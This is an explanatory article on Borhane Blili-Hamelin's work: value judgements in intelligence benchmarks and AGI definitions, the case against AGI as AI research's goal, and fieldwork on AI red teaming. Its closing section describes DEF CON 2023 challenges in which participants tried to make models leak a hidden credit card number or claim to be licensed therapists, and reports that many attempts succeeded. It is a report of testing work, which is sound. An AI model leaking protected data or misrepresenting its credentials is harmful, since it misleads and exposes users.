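# Borhane Blili-Hamelin on AGI as a research goal and on AI red teaming

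## Blili-Hamelin's background and the argument that measures of intelligence contain value judgements

Borhane Blili-Hamelin is a philosopher who works on how people test and judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. His publications on the subject, nearly all co-authored, cover the meaning of "intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, a contested name for AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks). They also cover how organisations practise red teaming (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave) and how outsiders can report flaws they find in AI systems.

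Blili-Hamelin received his doctorate from Columbia University in May 2019. According to his CV, his dissertation was on Hegel, for whom disagreement about what matters never goes away. That idea returns in Blili-Hamelin's papers on AI. Data & Society, a research institute where he is an affiliate, describes him in its undated biography *Borhane Blili-Hamelin* as an officer of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), the nonprofit that runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), and a senior consultant on algorithmic audits at the firm BABL AI. He also coordinated AVID's part in the 2023 red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The Brown Institute, a joint venture of Columbia and Stanford, supported his work with a grant. Its project page *AVID* lists him on the 2023–2024 team, and its profile *Borhane Blili-Hamelin* lists him as the database's taxonomy lead.

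It is hard to tell which of these posts he still holds. BABL AI named him as a senior consultant when he attended a US government consortium's meeting in December 2024. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new system for flaw reports, lists Nathan Butters as the author from ARVA and does not list Blili-Hamelin, though the team also consulted three unnamed people from ARVA and AVID. Blili-Hamelin's traceable publications stop in 2025.

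### Intelligence as a thick concept

The papers on intelligence start from the idea of a thick concept, a term from moral philosophy for a concept that both describes and evaluates, unlike "good", which only evaluates, or "weighs 70 kilograms", which only describes. Calling a colleague open-minded describes how she reacts to new evidence and also praises her for it. Similarly, a doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and judges its condition desirable.

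In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) apply this to intelligence, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. They mean intelligence as a matter of degree, which one pupil or program can have more of than another, and leave aside the sense in which people ask whether there is intelligent life on other planets. In the graded sense, "intelligent" is a term of praise, so observation alone cannot settle which abilities count as intelligence. People have to decide which abilities deserve the praise, and they disagree both across cultures and among experts within a single culture.

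### Where the choices lie in a test

*Making Intelligence* compares IQ tests with AI benchmarks, and the comparison does not depend on machines thinking as people do. An IQ test scores people on standard tasks and combines the scores. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, does the same for AI systems.

The designers of either kind of test must first choose the tasks. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify children with learning difficulties, and a purpose like that helps determine what a test contains. AI researchers can use only a few of the enormous number of possible tasks. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, has eight, and its designers average the eight scores into one number, which they present as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding. Deborah Raji and colleagues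 objected in 2021 that no benchmark could be universal, and that SuperGLUE's tasks seemed to have been chosen for convenience.

The designers of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, 2022) instead chose uses of language models that they thought socially important, including a toxicity-detection task that SuperGLUE lacks. They scored the systems on several measures, so that readers can see when a gain in accuracy comes with a loss on another measure. They describe their tasks as contested, list what is missing and expect to revise the set. As a result, HELM does not readily yield a ranking. Its designers grant that a single score sometimes makes a decision simpler. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li respond that preferring the simple ranking is itself a social and political choice.

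An invented example shows how the ranking of two systems can depend on how their scores are averaged. System A scores 90 on translation and 50 on arithmetic, while system B scores 70 and 80. With equal weights, B leads by 75 to 70. If translation counts three times as much as arithmetic, A leads by 80 to 72.5. The two tie when translation carries 60 per cent of the weight, and further testing of A or B can't settle whether its weight should be higher or lower than that. A translation agency and an accounting firm would choose different weights, each with good reason. Equal weighting is also a choice, though it can look neutral.

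Once designers have chosen the tasks, they still have to show that the scores mean something. A test has internal validity if it gives similar results on similar data. AI researchers usually check at least this much by holding back part of a dataset and testing the system on it. External validity is the degree to which a measurement tracks something real outside the test, and there are several kinds. Scores might agree with other accepted measures of the same thing (convergent validity), predict outcomes that ought to go with it (predictive validity), or carry over from the laboratory to ordinary life (ecological validity). A test can do well on one of these and badly on another, so researchers have to decide which matters most.

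Psychologists often defend IQ by pointing out that it predicts health, schooling and employment. Without contesting those correlations, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that researchers look to health and employment because people care about them. Measuring AI involves value judgements too. For example, the designers of a toxicity benchmark must decide whether its labels should reflect what people find abusive in one country or in many. They also think values should play this role, for a reason philosophers call inductive risk. If a mistaken conclusion would do great social harm, a researcher should ask for more evidence before drawing it.

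Tests can also entrench what they measure. If a school gives more resources to pupils with high scores, those pupils will tend to do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted a success it helped cause. Something similar may happen in AI research. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve matching sequences, which suits transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Good scores bring a design more money, hardware and software, which raise its scores further.

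The evidence here is weaker than for the choice of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li raise the possibility that Bayesian models, a rival approach built on explicit probabilities, would have done as well with the same investment, but they say that nobody knows. Lock-in is therefore plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown, and transformers may simply have been better.

The two authors' practical recommendations are fairly modest. Benchmark designers should write down the values behind their choices, and conferences should give ethics reviewers guidelines for asking about those values.

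### The choices inside definitions of AGI

Claims about AGI often lack even the list of tasks that a benchmark provides. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test of AGI is generally accepted.

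In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sorted the many existing definitions of AGI by the choices they contain. They argue that every definition rests on some view of what is worth building. Many of the choices are about what to emphasize, and a single definition can make several of them.

The most visible value judgement concerns economic value. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. Neither measure counts unpaid care for a relative, although few people would call such care worthless or easy.

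Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a machine must be able to do physical tasks. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that it should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Leaving physical tasks out of a definition implies that mental work is what counts, and steers research towards it.

Definitions also differ over whether the inner workings matter. Some require consciousness or human-like learning, while others look only at what a system can do. Blili-Hamelin and two colleagues accept that there is a good reason to leave processes out that doesn't depend on ethics, because whether human-like results need human-like processes is an empirical question that a definition should not decide in advance. But they say researchers usually argue from practicality instead. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, for instance, holds that building human-like processes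 into AI wastes effort better spent on general methods that improve with more computing power. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that to call a method practical, one needs to know for what purpose and for whose benefit.

Most people who use the term AGI insist on generality, the ability to do well at nearly everything, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom cares whether machines match human intelligence as a means of achieving goals, and leaves open what mix of abilities that would take. Intelligence is also usually treated as a property of one person or one system, whereas Bostrom extends it to groups that solve problems, such as firms, research communities and humanity as a whole.

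Anyone measuring an AI system's intelligence has to decide whether "the system" means a bare model, a model with its surrounding software or several models working together, and this choice now makes a large difference to what the system can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. A stronger internal OpenAI model produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra formalised and verified it.

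A deeper choice is whether intelligence includes judging goals as well as achieving them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. By that definition, a machine that covers the world in paperclips could be supremely intelligent, because only its ability to achieve its goals counts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to an alternative definition that includes judging what is worth pursuing. A machine that was intelligent in this sense could object to its instructions. Which of the two machines people would rather live with is plainly a question of values, though a defender of the narrower definition can say that it separates achieving goals from judging them so that researchers can study each ability.

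Even requiring AGI to be measurable favours some people over others. Common standards let large institutions compare and automate, and weaker groups sometimes resist them by insisting that certain things can't be measured. The choice of tasks matters here as much as it did for benchmarks. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were bad at arithmetic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered arithmetic and logic essential. Models have since overcome this weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. But the 2023 disagreement was about which abilities matter most, and better models settle it only once they have every ability anyone had in mind.

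The argument is hardest to make about a definition whose designers try to stay neutral, such as the one Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 in "Levels of AGI". They grade systems by how widely and how well they perform, using levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. They said they wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, and they were willing to revise the definition later.

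Blili-Hamelin and colleagues still find several preferences in it. Morris and her co-authors leave out physical tasks without explaining why, although making coffee is no harder to score than writing an essay. They reject purely economic definitions because people value other things, even when those are harder to quantify, which is hard to reconcile with their wish for measurable criteria. They reject Suleyman and Bhaskar's money-making test partly because it might bring "alignment risks", meaning roughly that a system might pursue aims its makers did not intend. Avoiding such risks is thus a requirement they did not state at the start. It is also not obvious that one scale can serve all three of their aims. The best scale for assessing risk depends on which risks worry its designers most.

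The rejection of the money-making test is more telling than the missing physical tasks, which a revision could add, because a wish about how the technology should turn out influenced the definition of AGI. None of this shows that "Levels of AGI" is a bad scale. The three authors do not treat value-laden assumptions as flaws, but they want people to be able to see and argue about them.

### Who should choose

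If definitions of AGI rest on values, it matters whose values they are. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say the definitions now come mostly from people with power over the technology, and seldom from those it is likely to harm. One alternative they discuss is Blair Attard-Frost's account of intelligence as performance in a setting, in which an action's intelligence depends partly on the surroundings, the other people present and whoever does the measuring. This account fits real use better than a laboratory test does, but they admit that it makes systems in different settings hard to compare.

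Their other proposals are political. Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian have argued that a science of a thick concept such as well-being should get its values approved through a process that includes everyone with a stake in the research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the same for AI, and mention elected representatives and citizens' assemblies as ways to combine a public voice with expertise. The proposal draws on John Dewey's idea that democracy is a form of intelligence, a way for a society to solve its problems and correct its mistakes by argument and experiment.

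This goes well beyond the main remedy proposed in 2023, which was for designers to document their values. In 2024 the authors doubt that openness is enough, and they use an example from climate science to explain why. Developed countries supply 89 per cent of the government reviews of the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers. Publishing the value choices behind an emissions figure does little for readers who lack the training to work out what a different choice would have produced. The example is persuasive about the limits of documentation, but it also raises a problem for assemblies, whose members would need the same training or would have to trust someone who had it. The three authors do not say who would convene such a body for AGI, or what would oblige a company to listen to it.

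### Can a measure escape the argument?

Some defenders of IQ research think they can avoid the dispute. In 2019 the psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham proposed setting aside the contested word "intelligence" and studying a statistical quantity called Spearman's *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g*, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, is the hidden factor that researchers estimate from this shared variation. Researchers define *g* by calculation, so they don't have to rely on any culture's idea of intelligence. Warne and Burningham reported finding *g* in 31 non-Western nations.

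Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* is only the top level of what intelligence researchers study. The next level down consists of families of abilities, such as working memory, and the lowest consists of single tasks. By current estimates, *g* accounts for at most nearly half of the variation in IQ scores. Researchers disagree about how many families there are and what to call them, and some have long worried that *g* itself changes with the set of tests. Benchmark designers mostly work at the lower levels, picking and grouping tasks. Calculating *g* also can't explain why it deserves study. The usual reason is that it predicts how people fare in life, but what counts as faring well depends on what people value.

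The reply works against the claim that *g* settles what intelligence is. It is weaker against the use of *g* as a summary of test results, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow for. A researcher can use *g* as shorthand for a set of correlations without claiming anything about their causes. But used this way, *g* loses much of what made it interesting and comes close to the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 definition of intelligence as what the tests test.

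A critic can also accept that somebody chose the tasks but insist that the score is a fact, since System A did get 90 on translation regardless of what anyone values. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li agree, and they keep value-neutrality in this limited sense. Ethical values may help decide which tasks to use, what standards of validity to apply and whether to resist lock-in. Once researchers have answered those questions, only considerations that bear on truth may decide what the results show. Nobody may falsify records or select convenient data, even for a good cause.

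Given that concession, what remains of the argument mainly concerns the word "intelligence". Every science chooses its questions by interest, and a thermometer reading isn't political just because somebody wanted to know the temperature. Reporting that A scored 80 on a mix of three parts translation to one part arithmetic leaves nothing to dispute, but calling A more intelligent than B on that basis turns the choice of mix into a judgement about which abilities matter, and hides that choice from the reader.

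The invented systems A and B trade places when the weights change because each is strong where the other is weak. A third system with 95 on translation and 85 on arithmetic would beat both at any weighting. The more closely scores rise and fall together across tasks, the less a ranking depends on anyone's values, so a strong general factor in AI scores would weaken the argument about weights.

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues searched for such a factor by applying factor analysis, the statistical method behind *g*, to machines' results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the method cannot establish a cause, since different causal structures can produce the same correlations. A larger training budget, for example, could improve both translation and arithmetic without any common ability behind them. This is a sound objection to calling the factor "general intelligence", but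 not to using it for a stable ranking, which requires only the correlation. The ranking would still depend on which tasks are included, since adding coffee-making to translation and arithmetic may weaken the correlation.

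## The case against AGI as the goal of AI research

In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors turned from what AGI means to whether AI research should aim for it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues against making AGI the single overarching goal that guides the whole field. It is a position paper published at ICML, a large machine-learning conference that accepts papers about what researchers ought to do. The paper doesn't define AGI, because disagreement over the term's meaning is one of its main themes.

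The computer scientist Talia Ringer brought the group together in spring 2023. Hendrix (2025) interviewed three of the authors in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*. Blili-Hamelin, who had started that week as a data scientist at the Canadian bank TD, said he came to the subject through the parallel between research on human intelligence and the evaluation of AI. He was surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful".

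### Six traps

The authors describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes each trap worse and acknowledge that the traps overlap.

The Illusion of Consensus arises when people use the same word, assume they share a goal, and so don't argue about it. Salvaggio (2025), a co-author writing for himself in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, takes an example from a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. In it, AGI first meant a machine that does anything a person can do at a computer, only better. It then meant "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and finally systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs, which Salvaggio notes could include calculators. Blili-Hamelin and co-authors don't object to disagreement itself. Researchers who study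 fairness in AI also have incompatible definitions, but they know it and argue about them openly.

A vague goal also leads to weak experiments, a problem Blili-Hamelin and co-authors call "Supercharging Bad Science". If nobody has specified what counts as AGI, almost any result can pass for a step towards it. They cite a 2022 study in which researchers treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this corresponds to imagination in people. Researchers also confuse engineering with science. Engineers test whether a system works, while scientists test whether it works for the reason they proposed, and a good benchmark score answers only the first question. Researchers also often present exploratory work, in which they look for patterns, as if it had tested a hypothesis fixed in advance.

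Presuming Value-Neutrality, the subject of the earlier papers, means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's definition of "universal intelligence", which leaves the values behind it unexamined.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a goal can win out for reasons that have little to do with its merit, which they call the Goal Lottery. The idea extends the "hardware lottery" of the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2021 that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips suited to parallel processing had become available. One example in the paper is the pursuit of top benchmark scores. A record score brings money and reputation, but it may be a poor guide to how a model performs in use, because test questions leak into training data, developers fit their models too closely to the test, and real data vary more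 than the benchmark's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think media attention turned even ARC into another score to chase, although François Chollet and colleagues promoted that puzzle benchmark partly to encourage a wider range of approaches.

Generality Debt is the habit of calling a system general and putting off the decision about what it is for. It resembles technical debt, the programmers' term for a shortcut that creates more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including success at many kinds of task, success at tasks absent from the training data, and performance that surprises people. Borrowing a point from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, they add that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a system advertised for every environment does not have.

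Normalized Exclusion is the trap of leaving people out when setting goals. In December 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter says AGI should benefit all of humanity, yet two companies settled this test between themselves. Academic disciplines can be left out too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) supports this point, observing that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing. Cost also excludes people, since even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of the big companies.

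### What the authors want, and what they show

The three recommendations are to set specific goals, to pursue many of them, and to have a wider group of people choose them. That group should include end users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data, and people the results affect. Pursuing many goals could mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. Read strictly, the recommendations still allow AGI research as one project among several.

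If the field insists on one overarching goal, the authors propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is the weakest part of the paper. People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so adopting this goal risks the same false consensus. The authors answer that researchers already have good methods for checking whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic procedures could deal with some of the disagreement. But those methods work best when the group and its need are specified, which again favors specific goals over an overarching one.

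The paper cites research on each trap, much of it good evidence that the problem exists, and argues that talk of AGI aggravates it, but it contains no measurements of its own. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI, and that the vagueness of the term makes things much worse. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how much worse. Someone could find out by comparing papers that invoke AGI with papers on similar models that don't, and counting how many define their terms or state a hypothesis in advance. If the two groups did equally well, that would be evidence against the claim.

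Position papers seldom propose such a test. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, used a language model to classify 191 submitted position papers and found only one that stated what observation would undermine its position.

It is also unclear how many researchers have AGI as their goal. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites the position paper for the statement that AGI has become a north-star goal, but Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors took that premise from earlier writers. Salvaggio reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. AGI may be the goal of a few rich companies more than of the field, which would still matter because those companies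 own so much of the computing power.

### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and co-authors consider one rival view at length, that AGI is a good goal and the way to avoid the traps is to define it better. They concede that "Levels of AGI" arguably reduces the false consensus, because it separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and they cannot rule out that someone will do better.

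They make three replies. First, people often want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, and that aim conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, everybody can find something appealing in the words "intelligence" and "generality", so these words will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. Third, technology should serve people, and pursuing AGI tends to obscure their needs.

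*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which came out a few months later, is a good case on which to test these replies. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. It scores AI on ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

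| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition is specific. Hendrycks and colleagues list tasks under each ability so that anyone can check a system by hand. They reject the $100 billion test because the iPhone also earns billions without being intelligent. They give separate names to concepts that people often confuse with AGI, such as "Replacement AI", which does almost every job better and more cheaply than people, and "Pandemic AI", which can create dangerous new pathogens. Their co-author Kevin McGrew specializes in human intelligence testing,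 so they have not ignored that discipline.

They also admit that their examples are specific to English and that equal weights are only one reasonable option. No weighting puts GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, which does at least as well on every ability, but the choice of weights greatly affects how far GPT-5 is from AGI. It scores 90 per cent on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning alone, and 27.5 per cent on the three kinds of memory plus speed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when somebody prompts it.

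The reply about specific goals mostly fails against this definition. Defining AGI also doesn't oblige anyone to make it the only goal, although Hendrycks and his co-authors describe weak memory and invented facts as barriers to reaching it.

The reply about hype is much stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. They recommend reporting the whole profile, yet the only figures in their own abstract are the two totals. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the position paper, predicted in the interview with Hendrix that organisations would declare AGI achieved because so much money had gone into it. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman have since said that AGI has arrived, without using the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. A careful definition can evidently help researchers without much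 changing how people talk about AGI in public.

The reply about benefiting people is harder to apply to the work of Hendrycks and his co-authors, who set out to measure mental abilities and leave economic effects to others. Their score doesn't measure whether a system helps anyone, but that is a fault only if someone adopts the score as a goal.

### General models in 2026

Later events bear on the argument, though they were not responses to it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had sorted the papers into 372 groups and had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model thus solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In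 Shock* (2026) reported that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems. Forty-two per cent come with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs. Computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

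This is awkward for the idea of Generality Debt. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues feared that a vague pursuit of generality would come at the expense of capabilities people can use and check, but one model produced hundreds of specific results across most areas of mathematics. It also weakens the case for spreading computing power more evenly, since doing so might have delayed these results. On the other hand, the results were checkable because mathematicians had stated the problems exactly, and nobody needed the term AGI to judge them. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality outside mathematics, and that OpenAI's report was too vague to tell which. The proofs can be right without settling the question about AGI, much as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would expect.

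Some mathematicians doubt that solving problems is the right target even within mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that models can solve major open problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding has changed before, as with computer-assisted proofs, and will change again (*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

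The medallists' complaint resembles the one about chasing benchmark scores, but an open problem is a better target than a benchmark because solving it produces new knowledge and there is no answer key to leak into the training data. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results but had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in them.

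A recent US executive order supports the authors' argument. In September 2026 the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI under the new name, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out. AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so an official and an engineer can now use the same word for very different things. In December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that some agencies were still saying AI.

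*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, increasingly prefers to call the goal superintelligence. If researchers replaced AGI with superintelligence as their goal, they would have the same problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention superintelligence among the terms that people dispute in the same way as AGI.

### What follows for safety work centred on AGI

Many people who work on AI safety organise their efforts around AGI. Blili-Hamelin and co-authors object to letting one contested idea set the priorities, but neither the position paper nor the earlier papers on intelligence argue that AGI is impossible or that there is no risk of catastrophe. The co-authors also worry that people project utopias or dystopias onto AGI to support calls for power and resources, and the point about dystopias applies to safety advocates as much as to companies.

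Much safety work already meets the demand for specific goals. A team that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or can do AI research without human help, doesn't need to define AGI.

People who expect very capable systems soon can reasonably reply that no one can prepare for such a system without naming it, and that a list of separate dangers leaves out what one system could do by combining the abilities behind them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If so little time is left, spreading effort over many goals also looks harder to justify.

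Blili-Hamelin and colleagues leave room for this reply in a footnote, where they accept that strong consensus on one goal may become crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change. Whether AI is such a case depends largely on how near and how dangerous these systems are, and they take no position on that. Salvaggio did in his own article, arguing that AGI was unlikely in the near term. He cited the same survey, in which 76 per cent of researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce it. That was in March 2025, and the survey is now a poor guide to what is coming.

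Forecasters still disagree widely. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is for replacing AI researchers, while Erdil's 2040 is for automating all work, so the 13-year gap does not measure how far they disagree. If both had forecast "AGI", nobody could tell how much of the gap was real disagreement.

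## What fieldwork and interviews found about red teaming

Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors studied red teaming by watching people do it and interviewing them. The papers on intelligence and AGI rely instead on conceptual arguments and other people's publications.

### From war games to chatbots

The US military coined the term "red teaming" for Cold War exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for teams that try to break into their own organisation's systems. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) mention an older parallel, the devil's advocate whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

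In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast security red teaming with penetration testing, in which specialists look for ways into a particular system. A red team also examines the staff and procedures around the system, and its most useful finding may be that nobody has done a risk assessment. Some teams hold a "pre-mortem", in which everyone assumes a plan has already failed and works out why.

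Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and had it look for offensive and false output as well as security holes. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, three other developers published accounts of their own testing. Google DeepMind had a language model write the test prompts, OpenAI brought in experts, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose how they do adversarial testing.

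### DEF CON 2023

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would let the public test their language models at that summer's DEF CON. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran the event. Researchers attended from Data & Society and from ARVA, which was also a community partner in the event. In October, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and two others, described the event.

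More than 2,200 people took part in 50-minute slots, some more than once. They had access to eight models, from Google, Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Meta, Cohere and Stability AI. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to claim that it was a licensed therapist. Every challenge received more than 1,000 submissions. The credit card challenge received more than 2,000, of which over 1,000 succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as showing a vulnerability.

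That makes at least 21,000 submissions and roughly 10,000 successes, which is good evidence that the models of 2023 could not reliably keep information secret. But "about half" is the share of successes among the attempts participants chose to submit, not the models' failure rate. It doesn't show how many attempts participants made first or how often an ordinary user would run into the same behaviour.

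Friedler and colleagues say the exercise could not find "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to look for, because the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance. A participant who found another kind of harm had no challenge to enter it under. Some participants thought this meant the event was not red teaming. But the challenges limited only the harms, not the methods, so someone could still discover a new way of extracting the card number.

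The organisers wanted their list to prevent gaps in coverage. A practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues, whom they call Paras, found a list of known harms helpful when deciding what to test, but said that people who have one tend to fall back on it even when told to look further.

Friedler and colleagues think red teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw. Nobody will dispute that a model has failed if it gives out a credit card number it should have kept hidden, but testers will argue over whether a model is "fair", because fairness, like intelligence, is a thick concept. For red teaming to succeed, outsiders also need access to the system, the findings should be public, other kinds of assessment should go on alongside, and the developer needs a plan and resources for fixing what testers find. Red teaming also fails when a company treats it as a seal of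 approval, since it covers only the tests that somebody ran.

Their four recommendations follow from this:

- Use red teaming together with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.
- Give outsiders open access to the system.
- State openly what an exercise can and cannot assess.
- Have the staff and money to deal with the findings in place before the exercise starts.

The advice is sensible, but observations at DEF CON support only some of it. Observers could see how fixed challenges limited the search, but not what the eight companies did with the results, so the advice about follow-up is based on their interviews and reading.

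The contrast between card numbers and fairness is also slightly overstated. One of the 21 challenges was to make a model assert that some group of people is less "valuable" than others, and the organisers specified that this could mean importance, moral worth or deserving human rights. Judges can apply a rule like that fairly consistently, though their combined results wouldn't show that the model is fair.

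### What practitioners disagree about

For the 2025 report, Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed two more public events after DEF CON. At the AI Democracy Projects in January 2024, election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to questions about elections. The following month, participants at an event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, tested AI and tried out uses for it in Black life.

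The interviewers began with people in their own networks and asked them to suggest others. They say they did not want a statistically representative sample. One interviewee, the artist Eryk Salvaggio, later co-wrote the position paper on AGI with Blili-Hamelin, and another, the security specialist Will Pearce, helped ARVA with a grant application. All but one of the 26 interviewees were interviewed in 2023. The interviews can show that people disagree and what reasons they give, but not how common each opinion is, and they may not cover disagreements that have arisen since.

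From the interviews and the published literature, Singh and colleagues put together a routine of four steps that most exercises follow:

1. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers.
2. They give the group access to the system.
3. They invite it to find or provoke undesirable behaviour.
4. Someone analyses the evidence, in order to fix the problems and test future models.

In practice, the third step nearly always means prompting, or typing requests into the model and looking at the output. This is because no fixed set of questions covers a general-purpose model, which accepts almost any input and has uses its developers never thought of. Jasmine, who works on AI safety in industry, said that red teaming makes up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models.

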